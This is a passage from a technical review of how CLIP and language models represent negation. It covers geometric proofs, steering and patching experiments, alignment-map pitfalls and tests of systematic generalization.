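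Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, mention that a search for "not a yellow coat" brings up yellow coats. *Similarity Is Not Logic* measured the problem on everyday photos. For the query "a X", CLIP ranked images with X above images without it with an AUROC of 0.88. For "no X", the AUROC for ranking images without X first was 0.11, so CLIP ranked the images almost as if the query were "a X". Other researchers had fine-tuned five versions of CLIP to handle negation or word order better, and these scored between 0.09 and 0.19.

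### A proof that cosine similarity can't represent negation

Kang and colleagues argue that no amount of training could fix this. They imagine a simplified world with M objects, such as chairs and penguins, where M is no larger than the number of dimensions, and they let the networks place every vector ideally. The space must match images to the right objects, and it must also meet three requirements for negation:

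- "x" is less similar to "not x" than any other text is.
- An image of x is less similar to "not x" than to "y".
- "Not x" and "not y" are more similar to each other than "x" and "y" are, because many images match both negations.

The proof then has three steps.

1. No two objects are more alike than any others, so their vectors spread out evenly. Every pair has a cosine similarity of −1/(M − 1), and all the vectors add up to zero.
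2. "Not x" should be as close as possible to the images of all other objects and as far as possible from images of x. The vector that achieves this is −x.
3. The similarity of −x and −y equals that of x and y. "Not chair" and "not penguin" are therefore as dissimilar as "chair" and "penguin", which violates the third requirement.

Step 2 assumes more than the requirements do. They say only that some similarities must be larger than others, and −x isn't the only vector that satisfies them. For example, put three objects in a plane at angles of 120 degrees, let e be a vector of length 1 at right angles to the plane, and define

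not x = 0.6e − 0.8x.

| Pair | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| "x" and "not x" | −0.8 |
| "x" and "y" | −0.5 |
| "not x" and "not y" | 0.04 |
| "y" and "not x" | 0.4 |

If each image has the same vector as its object's name, all three requirements hold, and the images still match the right objects. So the proof rules out negation by full reversal, but not every way of representing negation in such a space.

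### A consistent "not" direction

The vector e in this example is a "not" direction that all negated texts share. CLIP seems to have a similar direction. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, the difference between CLIP's embeddings of "not X" and "X" has an average cosine similarity of 0.62 across concepts and an AUROC of 0.70 for ranking images.

The two numbers probably reflect different parts of the difference. A part that is the same for every concept can't exclude any particular concept, because it adds the same amount to an image's score whether the query is "not a cat" or "not a dog". In the example, only −0.8x affects how the images rank; e has no effect. A control in the same study supports this. The researchers isolated the part of "not a X" at right angles to "a X", which ranked images with an average AUROC of 0.65. When they swapped these parts between concepts, for instance using the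 one for dogs to rank images for "not a cat", the AUROC fell to 0.51.

CLIP can have a consistent "not" direction even though it fails at negation. The direction marks a text as negated, but the vector for "not a cat" still contains so much of "cat" that images of cats rank first. Amplifying the part of the vector at right angles to "cat" raised the AUROC from 0.12 to about 0.66. This didn't work for "neither A nor B", where the corresponding part favoured images that contained A and B (AUROC of 0.17 for the correct order), so amplifying it would strengthen the error. CLIP therefore doesn't encode negation as a single operation that works on any phrase.

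Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, used a "not" direction to improve searches. They had a language model negate 4,000 captions and trained a linear classifier to separate the originals from the negations, using hidden states from inside CLIP's text network. At layer 4 it was right at least 99 percent of the time, which shows only that polarity is easy to detect. They then took the classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, as a direction w and changed the hidden state h at every layer to

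(1 − α)h + α‖h‖w, with α = 0.13.

A second model judged the images retrieved for 900 short queries, such as a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier. With steering, the first image was suitable for 54.3 percent of the queries, up from 44.9 percent without it. A version of CLIP fine-tuned on 12 million examples reached 53.1 percent, although two other judges rated it slightly higher than steering. On a test with unusual scenes, steering raised the number of queries with a correct first image from six to eight, but the test had only ten queries.

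The same vector can help with different queries, probably because later layers combine it with the rest of the query. Adding it only to the final text vector would shift a given image's score by the same amount for every query. Sammani and colleagues used the method on queries that already contained a negation, so it strengthens an existing "not" rather than negating anything itself. They didn't compare w with a random direction, and they chose α by its effect on accuracy.

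### Negation as a region

Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025), in *SpaceVLM*, argue that "not a cat" should be a region of the space, because it leaves room for dogs, apples and everything else. They offer a short proof that no single vector n can separate other images from cat images by a positive margin:

1. Suppose every cat image scores at most β and every other image at least β + δ, where δ is positive.
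2. Choose m unrelated images without cats, whose vectors are almost at right angles. Their sum has a length of about √m, so their scores can't add up to more than that.
3. It follows that β + δ is at most 1/√m, which approaches 0 as m grows.

They take this to contradict the assumption that δ is positive, but it doesn't, because β can be negative. If n is the reversed vector for "cat", cat images might score −0.8 and unrelated images 0, which separates them clearly.

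The reversed vector, −x, also works in practice. *Similarity Is Not Logic* converted CLIP's similarity for "X" into a probability p that the image contains X and ranked the images by 1 − p. This reverses the ranking for "X", exactly as −x would, and its AUROC for "no X" was 0.89. A single vector can therefore exclude a concept about as well as CLIP can detect it, but CLIP's text network doesn't produce that vector when it reads "no X".

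The method in *SpaceVLM* handles captions of the form "A but not N":

1. A language model splits the caption into two affirmative ones, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of grass", and CLIP turns them into the vectors A and N.
2. Around each vector, the method draws a cap, which contains all vectors with a cosine similarity of at least t to it.
3. The target region is the part of A's cap that lies outside N's.
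4. The method scores images by their similarity to the centre of this region.

If ρ is the angle whose cosine is t, and θ is the angle between A and N, the centre is

d = [sin(ρ + θ/2) A − sin(ρ − θ/2) N] / sin θ.

For example, if t is 0.9 and A and N have a similarity of 0.8, then d = 1.16A − 0.21N. The similarity of d to N is 0.72, only slightly lower than A's, whereas Widdows's projection would reduce it to 0. The final score still uses a single vector, despite the argument for regions.

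When CLIP had to choose among four captions for a photo, the method raised its accuracy from 39.2 to 66.3 percent. When the right caption was purely negative, accuracy rose from 6.6 to 71.8 percent. In searches with negated queries, the right image was among the first five results 55.1 percent of the time, up from 47.9 percent and about the same as for affirmative queries (54.8 percent). Kang and colleagues' own remedy, a small network trained on the similarities between every word and every patch of the image, scored 48.6 percent on the caption questions. Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues reached 68.1 percent with the same version of CLIP.

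These are large gains, but much of the logical processing happens outside CLIP. The language model finds the "not" and identifies what it applies to, so the geometric operation only has to subtract one affirmative caption from another. Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model on examples from two of the test collections.

### Logic outside the vector space

*Similarity Is Not Logic* found a similar problem with "and" in CLIP. Replacing "and" with "or" changed the ranking of images about as little as rewording the query did. The scores for "A and B" followed the average of the scores for A and B more closely than they followed the smaller of the two. This kind of averaging could let a truth probe succeed on compound statements without detecting the connective.

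The study addressed this by using CLIP only to detect objects. A language model identifies the concepts and operators, CLIP estimates a probability for each concept, and fixed formulas combine the probabilities. "Not" is 1 − p, and "and" is the harmonic mean, which is idempotent, unlike the conceptors' AND. The result then corrects CLIP's original score. Accuracy rose from 58.3 to 85.5 percent on choosing between two captions, and from 51.0 to 80.5 percent on nested queries, such as "(A and B) or C" against "(A or B) and C". This is good evidence that CLIP provides usable inputs for logical operators, but the operators work on any concept because the researchers wrote them that way.

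*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) takes a similar approach with language models. Asher and Bhar argue that "not" should be an operation that limits how the text may continue, whereas models treat it as another token that contributes to their hidden states. Under their rule, if a model gives A a probability of p in some context, then "not A" must get 1 − p. The rule acts on output probabilities and doesn't change any hidden state, although they describe it as an operation on the model's internal representations.

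Further rules cover "and", and "if A then B" is rewritten as "not (A and not B)". If A has a probability of 0.8, and B has a probability of 0.9 given A, then "A and not B" has a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and "if A then B" has a probability of 0.92. The rules also require anything already stated to have a probability of 1, so "A and not A" gets exactly 0. Multiplying the truth values of "A" and "not A" doesn't guarantee this.

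Asher and Bhar also offer a proof that language models must be incoherent without such rules. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but a model must also give some probability to every other sentence. The proof relies on treating the probability that a sentence comes next as the probability that it is true. "It is raining" may be an unlikely next sentence because thousands of others are possible, whether or not it is raining. The proof is therefore a better argument against reading beliefs directly from next-token probabilities than for the claim that models must reason badly.

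The method was tested on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using a model fine-tuned only on examples without negation. Accuracy increased by 13 percent on one dataset and by 91 percent on another. The gains suggest that the model judged affirmative sentences well enough for negation to be applied from outside. They don't show whether the model has its own negation operation, since the method replaces the model's handling of "not".

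## Interventions: does the model itself use such an operation?

Rules that researchers add from outside, like Asher and Bhar's, don't show what a model does on its own when it reads "not". Finding out requires intervening while the model runs, which three studies from 2026 did for negation. They suggest that "not" shifts hidden states in a similar way across many different prompts, and that what later layers then do depends on what the "not" applies to.

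### Three kinds of intervention

Each transformer layer has two parts. Attention, which consists of several heads working in parallel, brings in information from earlier positions in the text. A small network called an MLP then processes each position separately. Researchers can change the output of either part, or the whole hidden state.

Activation patching copies a piece of one run into another:

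1. Run the model on "What is the capital of Spain?" and save its internal states.
2. Run it on "What is not the capital of Spain?", but replace one piece, such as the output of one attention head, with the saved version.
3. Measure how far the answer moves back towards "Madrid".

One way to measure this uses the gap g, which is the log-probability of the new answer ("Paris", say) minus that of the original answer ("Madrid"):

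share undone = (g_negated − g_patched) / (g_negated − g_original).

If the gap is −6 for the original question and 2 for the negated one, then "not" raises it by 8. Patching that lowers the gap from 2 to 0 has undone 2/8 of that effect, or 25 percent.

Steering works with averages instead:

1. Subtract the state for each original prompt from the state for its negated version, and average the differences.
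2. Add this average to the states of new prompts to imitate "not", or subtract it to remove the effect of "not".
3. Count how often the answer changes, and compare the result with that of a random vector of the same length.

Patching can bring back "Madrid" just because the patched piece comes from a run that gave that answer and already contains it. An average over many prompts contains almost no information about Spain, so if subtracting it brings back "Madrid", the model must have produced the answer from information that "not" left intact.

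Learned alignment, usually called distributed alignment search, tests a specific hypothesis about the model's algorithm:

1. Write down an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as "is the statement negated?".
2. Train a map that rearranges the hidden state so that a few of its coordinates hold this variable.
3. Swap those coordinates between two statements and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

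For example, if "Paris is in France" receives the polarity of "Rome is not in Spain", the model should label it false. The score is the share of new pairs on which the model's output matches the prediction.

With a linear map, the swap replaces a statement's state h with h + UUᵀ(h′ − h), where h′ is the other statement's state and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors. Suppose U has one column, (0.6, 0.8), and the states are h = (2, 1) and h′ = (1, −2). Their components along that direction are 2 and −1, so the swap subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) from h and gives (0.2, −1.4). The component of h perpendicular to that direction stays the same.

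### Sensitive to "not", but often wrong

*How Language Models Process Negation* used 648 pairs of prompts, covering 162 questions in four wordings. For example, one prompt is "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and the other replaces "not" with "indeed". The researchers compared the probabilities that six models of around 7 billion parameters gave to a correct answer for each version, such as "dog" for "not" and "frog" for "indeed".

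| Model | Correct with "indeed" | Correct with "not" | Sensitivity | Correct with "not", later attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

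Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which "not" makes "dog" more likely relative to "frog" than "indeed" does. Any increase counts. If "frog" is 100 times as likely as "dog" with "indeed" and 90 times as likely with "not", the model is sensitive to "not" but still gives the wrong answer. So the high sensitivity shows that "not" almost always has an effect in the right direction, but it doesn't measure the size of that effect. Some of the difference could come from "indeed", which may make "frog" more likely.

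The study attributes many of the wrong answers to attention in the middle-to-late layers, which promotes words associated with "amphibian" even when "not" comes before it. To test this, the researchers blocked attention from a chosen layer onwards, so that each token could attend only to itself and to a marker at the start of the text. Accuracy rose to between 64 and 69 percent (last column). These figures are probably a little high, because the researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so this attention explains only part of the problem.

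In Llama, blocking attention worked best when it started at layer 17 of 32. Blocking it only in much later layers made little difference, so the interference comes from just past the middle of the network.

### Building "not Y" or suppressing Y

A model could answer the amphibian question in two ways. It could promote animals in general and then suppress amphibians, or it could construct a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly promotes mammals and other alternatives. *How Language Models Process Negation* found evidence of both in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

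By layer 4, a classifier could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal state at "amphibian" whether "not" came before it. Attention around layer 14 of Llama then carries information about the negated phrase to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. When the researchers blocked this attention, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply.

To see what this attention contributes, they converted its output into scores for every word in the vocabulary. The attention promoted "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for places not near the ocean. Another language model then searched the ten most promoted and ten most suppressed words at each of nine layers. It found a promoted word related to "not Y" in more than 80 percent of examples and a suppressed word related to Y in more than 30 percent. Both kinds of word were most common at layer 14, where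 blocking attention did the most damage.

Searching ten words in each of nine layers gives 90 chances to find a match, which makes the 80 percent figure less impressive. The study doesn't report the same search on affirmative prompts, which would have shown how often such words appear without negation. The comparison with suppression is also uncertain, because strongly suppressed words are often hard to interpret and counting only the recognizable ones may underestimate how much the model suppresses.

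Even if the construction is real, it may not be logical negation. "America" is only one of the places outside Asia, and "solid" leaves out liquids, which are also not gases. The promoted words look more like the plausible alternatives that Kruszewski and colleagues found in conversation. A model could also produce "solid" from "not gas" by recalling a learned contrast, much as an antonym map does, without an operation that works on any Y.

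### Repeating the original answer

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built a much larger test from six existing question collections. It has 105,048 pairs, such as "What is the capital of India?" and "What is not the capital of India?" Other pairs use "n't", "never" or "by no means" instead of "not". They counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly changed its answer when the question was negated, and checked whether the new answer was of the right kind, such as a city for the question about India.

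| Model | Answer changed | New answer of the right kind |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.9% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 39.1% | 94.3% |
| OLMo 3-7B-Instruct | 46.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 47.4% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 62.6% | 97.8% |

Even the best of these models repeated its original answer 37 percent of the time. In some of these cases, the model may have processed the negation. People rarely ask what is by no means the capital of India, so a model might treat the question as a mistake and answer the one the user probably meant.

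Models repeated their original answer to a negated question more often when they had been more confident in it. They also tended to give one favorite answer to many negated questions of the same type. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and question collection, the model was less likely to change its original answer when that answer was also the favorite. Gemma 3-12B changed 34.2 percent of its answers when the two matched and 53.2 percent when they differed. An operation that excluded whatever answer it was given would not depend on whether that answer was the favorite.

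### A shared shift

To find out how "not" changes the answer, Yoon and colleagues studied cases where a model had switched to a suitable alternative. Most of their analysis concerns Gemma 3-12B. They patched the information that attention passes between particular words, and found that only 1.3 percent of the effect, by the gap measure, travels directly from "not" to the end of the prompt. Information from "not" first reaches words like "the capital of", mostly in layers 8 to 11. These and other words then affect the end of the prompt in layers 22 to 25.

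"Not" changes the hidden state at the end of the prompt in a similar direction for different questions. At layer 22, the average cosine similarity between each change and the mean change was 0.853. *Similarity Is Not Logic* compared individual changes with one another, so its figure of 0.62 isn't directly comparable. If all the changes are about equally long, a similarity of 0.853 to the mean corresponds to an average of about 0.73 between pairs (0.853²). The changes can still differ between questions, since a change with a similarity of 0.853 has a component at right angles to the mean that is about half as long as the change itself.

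Yoon and colleagues then subtracted the mean change from the states of negated prompts. In Gemma 3-12B, this restored the original answer in up to 48.6 percent of cases. In those cases, the model must still have had access to the information needed to answer the original question. The results for all four models come from one fixed layer each:

| Model | Layer | Original answer, no intervention | Original answer, mean change subtracted | Share of the effect undone |
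|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 18 | 13.8% | 40.1% | 22.1% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 24 | 4.6% | 41.8% | 24.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 24 | 19.6% | 19.7% | −1.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 | 1.1% | 11.6% | 0.5% |

The method clearly worked in the two Gemma models, but it did nothing in Llama and little in Qwen. Layer 24 may have been a poor choice for Llama. A follow-up on factual questions subtracted the mean at layer 14 and kept doing so while the model wrote its answer. This undid 21 percent of the effect, but Llama still gave the original answer in only 21.3 percent of cases. The evidence for a shared shift that controls the answer is therefore much stronger for Gemma than for models in general.

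### What happens after the shift

In later layers of Gemma 3-12B, some attention heads respond to the shift by drawing less on the words that identify the answer, such as "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". Others draw more on words such as "the capital of" and promote cities in general. Certain MLP neurons then promote a particular city.

Yoon and colleagues tested these components by patching in their values from the original question. Restoring five heads undid 21.4 percent of the effect of "not", compared with 2.1 percent for random heads from the same layers. Restoring 256 neurons undid 24.7 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for random neurons. Restoring both sets undid 35.2 percent, so most of the effect must involve other components as well.

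On factual questions, subtracting the shared shift, measured as the mean change, restored the original answer in 56.6 percent of cases. This fell to 17.4 percent when the researchers also set the selected heads and neurons back to their values on the negated prompt. In this model, much of the shift's influence therefore passes through these heads and neurons.

Describing the neurons as "promoting an alternative" oversimplifies their role. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the change that "not" causes in them, the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.26 and that of the alternative fell by 1.06. The alternative became more likely relative to the original answer mainly because the original answer's log-probability fell so much.

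This emphasis on suppression seems to conflict with *How Language Models Process Negation*, which gives construction the larger role, but the prompts differ. "Not an amphibian" describes a group that a model can represent, such as mammals, while "not the capital of Spain" describes nothing more specific than other cities. Also, one study measured suppression by counting recognizable words and the other by intervening.

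Yoon and colleagues also used learned alignment. They trained two linear maps on questions without negation, one for the kind of answer and one for the choice among answers of that kind. Each map used only four dimensions, and swapping these between new questions had much larger effects than swapping four random dimensions. "Not" mostly preserved the coordinates for the kind of answer, but it moved the coordinates for the choice of answer in a similar direction across questions, towards the answer the model favored.

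### Why a shared shift isn't one linear "not"

"Not" adds roughly the same vector v to every state. This shared shift resembles a simple negation operator, but it can't reverse truth values, as shown in the theory section. It also can't reliably change answers unless a later step is non-linear.

Suppose everything after the shift were linear. Adding v would then change the score of each city by a fixed amount, whatever the question. Let the correct capital start with a score of 5 and the other cities with 0, and let v add 6 to "Paris":

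| Question | Madrid | Rome | Paris | Top answer after adding v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not the capital of Spain | 5 | 0 | 6 | Paris |
| Not the capital of Italy | 0 | 5 | 6 | Paris |
| Not the capital of France | 0 | 0 | 11 | Paris |

The shift works for Spain and Italy and fails for France. No other choice of v would fix this, because whichever city gets the largest boost still ranks first for its own country. With many countries in the test set, the operator could still be right almost every time.

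Gemma shows a weaker version of this failure. It repeats an answer more often when that answer is its favorite alternative, but it still changes its answer in 34.2 percent of those cases. A fixed boost could not cause those changes, so something after the shift must depend on the question.

The weakened retrieval is the part of the process that most resembles a general "not", because the same signal can suppress different answers. An attention head multiplies its weights by the information at each word, so lowering the weight on the words that identify the answer reduces the contribution of "Madrid" for Spain and of "Paris" for France. In one head, this weight fell from 36.3 to 8.6 percent in successful cases and from 38.1 to 17.2 percent in failed ones. However, this operation multiplies the signal by the content, which no linear map of the hidden state can do, and it only weakens the answer.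 No single head accounts for much of the effect, and restoring what this one draws from those words undid only 0.8 percent of it.

Other parts of the process are more specific to individual relations. Yoon and colleagues selected the 256 most important neurons for each relation, such as capitals or occupations, and the 256 most important across all relations. On average, only 21.5 percent of the neurons selected for a single relation were also in the set selected across all relations.

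An operator fitted at layer 22 of Gemma would probably be close to "add v", and it might predict the states of negated prompts well. But it would describe a signal that "not" is present, much like the vectors that trigger a task in function vector experiments, and leave out the later steps that change the answer. None of these experiments used double negation, so they don't show whether a second "not" cancels the signal or strengthens it.

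### Training the model to change its answer

Yoon and colleagues also trained Gemma 3-12B to handle negation better, which gives a useful example of a misleading score. Their own method takes the change that "not" already makes to the model's output scores and extends it until another answer wins:

target = original scores + β × (negated scores − original scores), with β ≥ 1.

Answers the model was more confident in need a larger margin, and so usually a larger β. The researchers compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning on alternative answers, and with two methods that penalize the original answer or rank it lower. For each type of question, diversity is 100 percent minus the share of the most common answer.

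| Training on PopQA questions | Answer changed | Right kind of answer | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 99.7% | 90.9% |
| Extending the model's own change | 96.6% | 99.9% | 86.5% |
| Fine-tuning on alternatives | 96.8% | 100.0% | 8.0% |
| Penalizing the original answer | 99.95% | 54.0% | 75.2% |
| Ranking down the original answer | 100.0% | 42.8% | 73.6% |

Fine-tuning on alternatives taught the model to give almost the same answer to every question of a given type, like the fixed boost for "Paris" in the toy example, even though its results in the first two columns are nearly perfect. When the original answer was also the model's most frequent answer to negated questions, the model changed it 18.8 percent of the time, down from 34.2 percent before fine-tuning.

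The new method raised this figure only to 40.2 percent. It also worked on the five collections not used in training, where the share of changed answers rose from 46.9 to 85.0 percent. So "not" usually pushes Gemma's output in a useful direction, but often not far enough. The reason it falls short is less clear. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the original answer has too much support, but they found that selected attention heads gave it no more support in failed cases than in successful ones.

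### Six operations on sentence pairs

Aljaafari, Valentino and Freitas (2026), in *Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?*, asked whether models distinguish negation from other changes of meaning. They used 1,800 examples in which a model judges whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. If a company hired three new engineers last month, then "The company hired new engineers" follows. The researchers changed this hypothesis in six ways:

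| Operation | Changed part | Intended label |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | did not hire | contradiction |
| Antonymy | fired | contradiction |
| Quantification | no new engineers | contradiction |
| Abstraction | new staff | neither |
| Specification | new software engineers | neither |
| Co-hyponymy | new designers | neither |

At least one of these labels seems wrong. A company that hired engineers also hired staff, so the abstraction example should still follow from the premise. Results for that operation are therefore hard to interpret.

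For each example, Aljaafari and colleagues subtracted the hidden state for the original hypothesis from the hidden state for the changed one. Across four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, a linear classifier identified the operation from this difference with 84.8 to 99 percent accuracy, compared with 17 percent for guessing. These figures use the best layer for each part of each model.

Much of that accuracy may come from the label. If a model's states distinguish only "contradiction" from "neither", a classifier can rule out three of the six operations. When the researchers compared only operations with the same label, accuracy fell to 54 percent for contradictions and 66 percent for the others, where guessing gives 33 percent. So the states do contain information about the operation itself, but less than the overall accuracy suggests. Some of that information may also be superficial.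 In Qwen2.5-3B, the output of the MLP in layer 1 was enough for 95.9 percent accuracy, and layer 1 is very early for a model to represent the meaning of a sentence. The words "did not", for example, may be enough to identify a negation.

The researchers also found four main directions of variation for each operation and compared how far its own changes and those of other operations extended along them. The ratio of squared lengths, own to other, averaged 2.13 for abstraction and 1.03 for negation, so the directions fitted to negation captured other changes of meaning almost as well.

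### Inducing negation and undoing it

Aljaafari and colleagues then tried to induce each operation by adding a vector to the state for an original hypothesis, and to undo it by subtracting the vector from the state for a changed one. They compared two choices of vector, the mean change and a "principal" direction that captures the largest part of the changes. Steering worked in three of the four models. It had almost no effect in Gemma-3-4B, even though that model's operations were the most distinct by the ratio above. A clear pattern in the states therefore doesn't guarantee that an analyst can use it to steer the model.

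For negation, the shares of examples that changed to the intended label were:

| Model | Inducing, mean change | Inducing, principal direction | Undoing, mean change | Undoing, principal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 96% | 56% | 28% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56% | 6% | 30% | 62% |

The mean change nearly always induced negation in Phi-3 but rarely undid it, and the reverse was true in Qwen2.5-3B. In Qwen3-1.7B, the mean change was better for inducing negation and the principal direction for undoing it. These differences suggest that negation doesn't simply add the vector, because subtracting it should then work about as well as adding it.

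The models could use the same operation for both tasks and still show this asymmetry. A label changes only when the state crosses a boundary, so success also depends on how far the original and negated examples are from that boundary. If a model already tends to predict "contradiction", a small change to the state is enough to produce that label, but a large one is needed to remove it. The percentages also come from the best of many combinations of layer and strength, and the effects were much weaker with smaller vectors.

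Steering also can't easily separate negation from contradiction, since a vector that makes any pair of sentences look contradictory would score just as well. Aljaafari and colleagues applied each operation's principal direction to examples of the other operations and found little interference, with negation causing the least. But the principal direction for negation hardly induced negation in two of the three steerable models, so its failure to induce other operations is unsurprising. A better test would add the mean change instead, including to hypotheses that are already negated, where logical "not" should change the label back and a vector for contradiction should leave it unchanged.

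### When any algorithm fits any network

Learned alignment has a more fundamental problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map from hidden states to an algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complex, then any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. The proof has some further conditions, which are mild in practice:

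- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, so no layer loses information.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one hidden state that leads to it.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

An example shows why this is plausible. Suppose the algorithm stores whether the core claim is true and whether the statement is negated. A sufficiently complex map can act as a lookup table, as described in the section on control baselines, and return both variables for every statement. After a swap, the variables might be "true core claim, negated", for which the algorithm outputs "false". The map only has to convert this combination into a hidden state that makes the network output "false", and at least one such state exists. The map then combines the two variables, and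 the network could be using a completely different method.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this in experiments, including some with networks that can't do their task. In one task, a small network received four items and had to decide whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. This is the opposite of XOR, so its structure is much like that of combining a core claim with a negation. With linear maps, the network's match to an algorithm that computes both equalities fell substantially in the third layer. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80 percent even for a network with random weights.

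They also used language models from the Pythia family with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm stored only the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps aligned it perfectly with untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but a map with eight layers scored almost perfectly throughout training.

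Even if such a map exists, training may not find it. For an algorithm that copies the first item before comparing anything, the match stayed around 50 percent with every kind of map, apparently because even the non-linear ones weren't powerful enough. In the experiment with names, the maps also failed on test sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training. They had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to read the order.

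### Does a linear map solve the problem?

Allowing only linear maps, as most studies do, reduces this problem because a linear map can't perform an arbitrary lookup. In the Pythia experiment, the linear map's score followed the model's own accuracy fairly closely and became nearly perfect only after full training. But the result is meaningful only if the model stores the relevant variable linearly. If it doesn't, a linear map can miss a variable that the model uses, and a more complex map brings the problem back. Sutter and colleagues also found cases in which even a linear map scored higher than the model, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

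The linear assumption is reasonable for some variables involved in negation and doubtful for others. Simple classifiers can detect the presence of "not" from hidden states, and transfer tests support a linear truth direction in some layers. There is no similar evidence for a variable such as "everything except Madrid". A linear map identifies only where the model stores a variable. The model can still compute that variable non-linearly, as it must for the truth of negated statements.

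The theorem doesn't undermine all the interventions described here. Patching uses states the model produced, with no trained map. The mean change is a single vector that nobody optimized to produce a particular answer. Yoon and colleagues did train their alignment maps, but they kept the maps linear, limited them to four dimensions and tested them on new questions.

The risk is greater when an analyst trains a flexible map and reports only that the model's output matches the algorithm's, without testing the map on new topics or fitting the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the model.

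## Held-out combinations: tests of systematic generalization

Testing a map on new topics doesn't show whether it can handle new combinations of familiar parts. Anyone who understands "not", "and" and the statements P and Q also understands "not (P and Q)", even if they have never seen it before. To test networks for this ability, researchers leave some combinations of familiar parts out of the training data and then score the network on them. Most of these tests score a network's answers rather than a map fitted to its hidden states, but their lessons about test design apply to both.

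### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that people who understand "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John". They called this systematicity and used it to argue that neural networks are poor models of the mind. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, stress that the argument is about representations:

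1. The two sentences have the same parts, and each part contributes about the same meaning to both.
2. A mind that represents the parts separately and combines them by rules can understand both sentences or neither.
3. A network doesn't have to represent the parts separately, so nothing guarantees that a network that handles one sentence will handle the other.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates this with a language that has only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker could store them as a list and behave perfectly. But the list wouldn't explain why every speaker knows all four, since a list of three is just as possible.

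Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network might implement a system of symbols. According to *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), they thought the network's internal states would then be irrelevant to psychology. Paul Smolensky, one of their main opponents, accepted that networks need a special explanation for systematicity. He proposed multiplying a vector for each role, such as the lover, by a vector for whoever fills it, much as Grefenstette's tensors multiply truth values.

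Vegner and colleagues distinguish behavioural systematicity, which means giving correct outputs for new combinations, from representational systematicity, which means having internal states with the right parts and structure. A network that relies on a shortcut can have the first without the second. The reverse also seems possible. They describe a 2024 experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues in which a probe could read the relevant variables from a transformer's states, but the transformer failed on new combinations, where it didn't use those variables.

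### What counts as a new combination

In 1994 Robert Hadley defined three levels of systematicity by what the training data leave out. Vegner and colleagues use these levels to classify modern tests.

| Level | What is new in the test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The combination, though each word has occurred in the same position | "Mary loves John", after "Mary loves Jim" and "Jim loves John" |
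| Quasi | The same, including inside embedded clauses | "Jim knows that Mary loves John" |
| Strong | The position of a word | "The baby liked the hedgehog", after "hedgehog" has occurred only as a subject |

A random split usually tests only the weak level, because most words turn up in most positions somewhere in the training data.

The choice of split made an enormous difference in SCAN, a test that Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity*. A network has to translate commands into actions, so "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. The language has 13 words and 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, and reported the best result for each split:

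| Test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of the commands | 99.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

In the last split, the networks had seen "run twice", "walk twice" and many similar commands, but they still couldn't apply "twice" to "jump".

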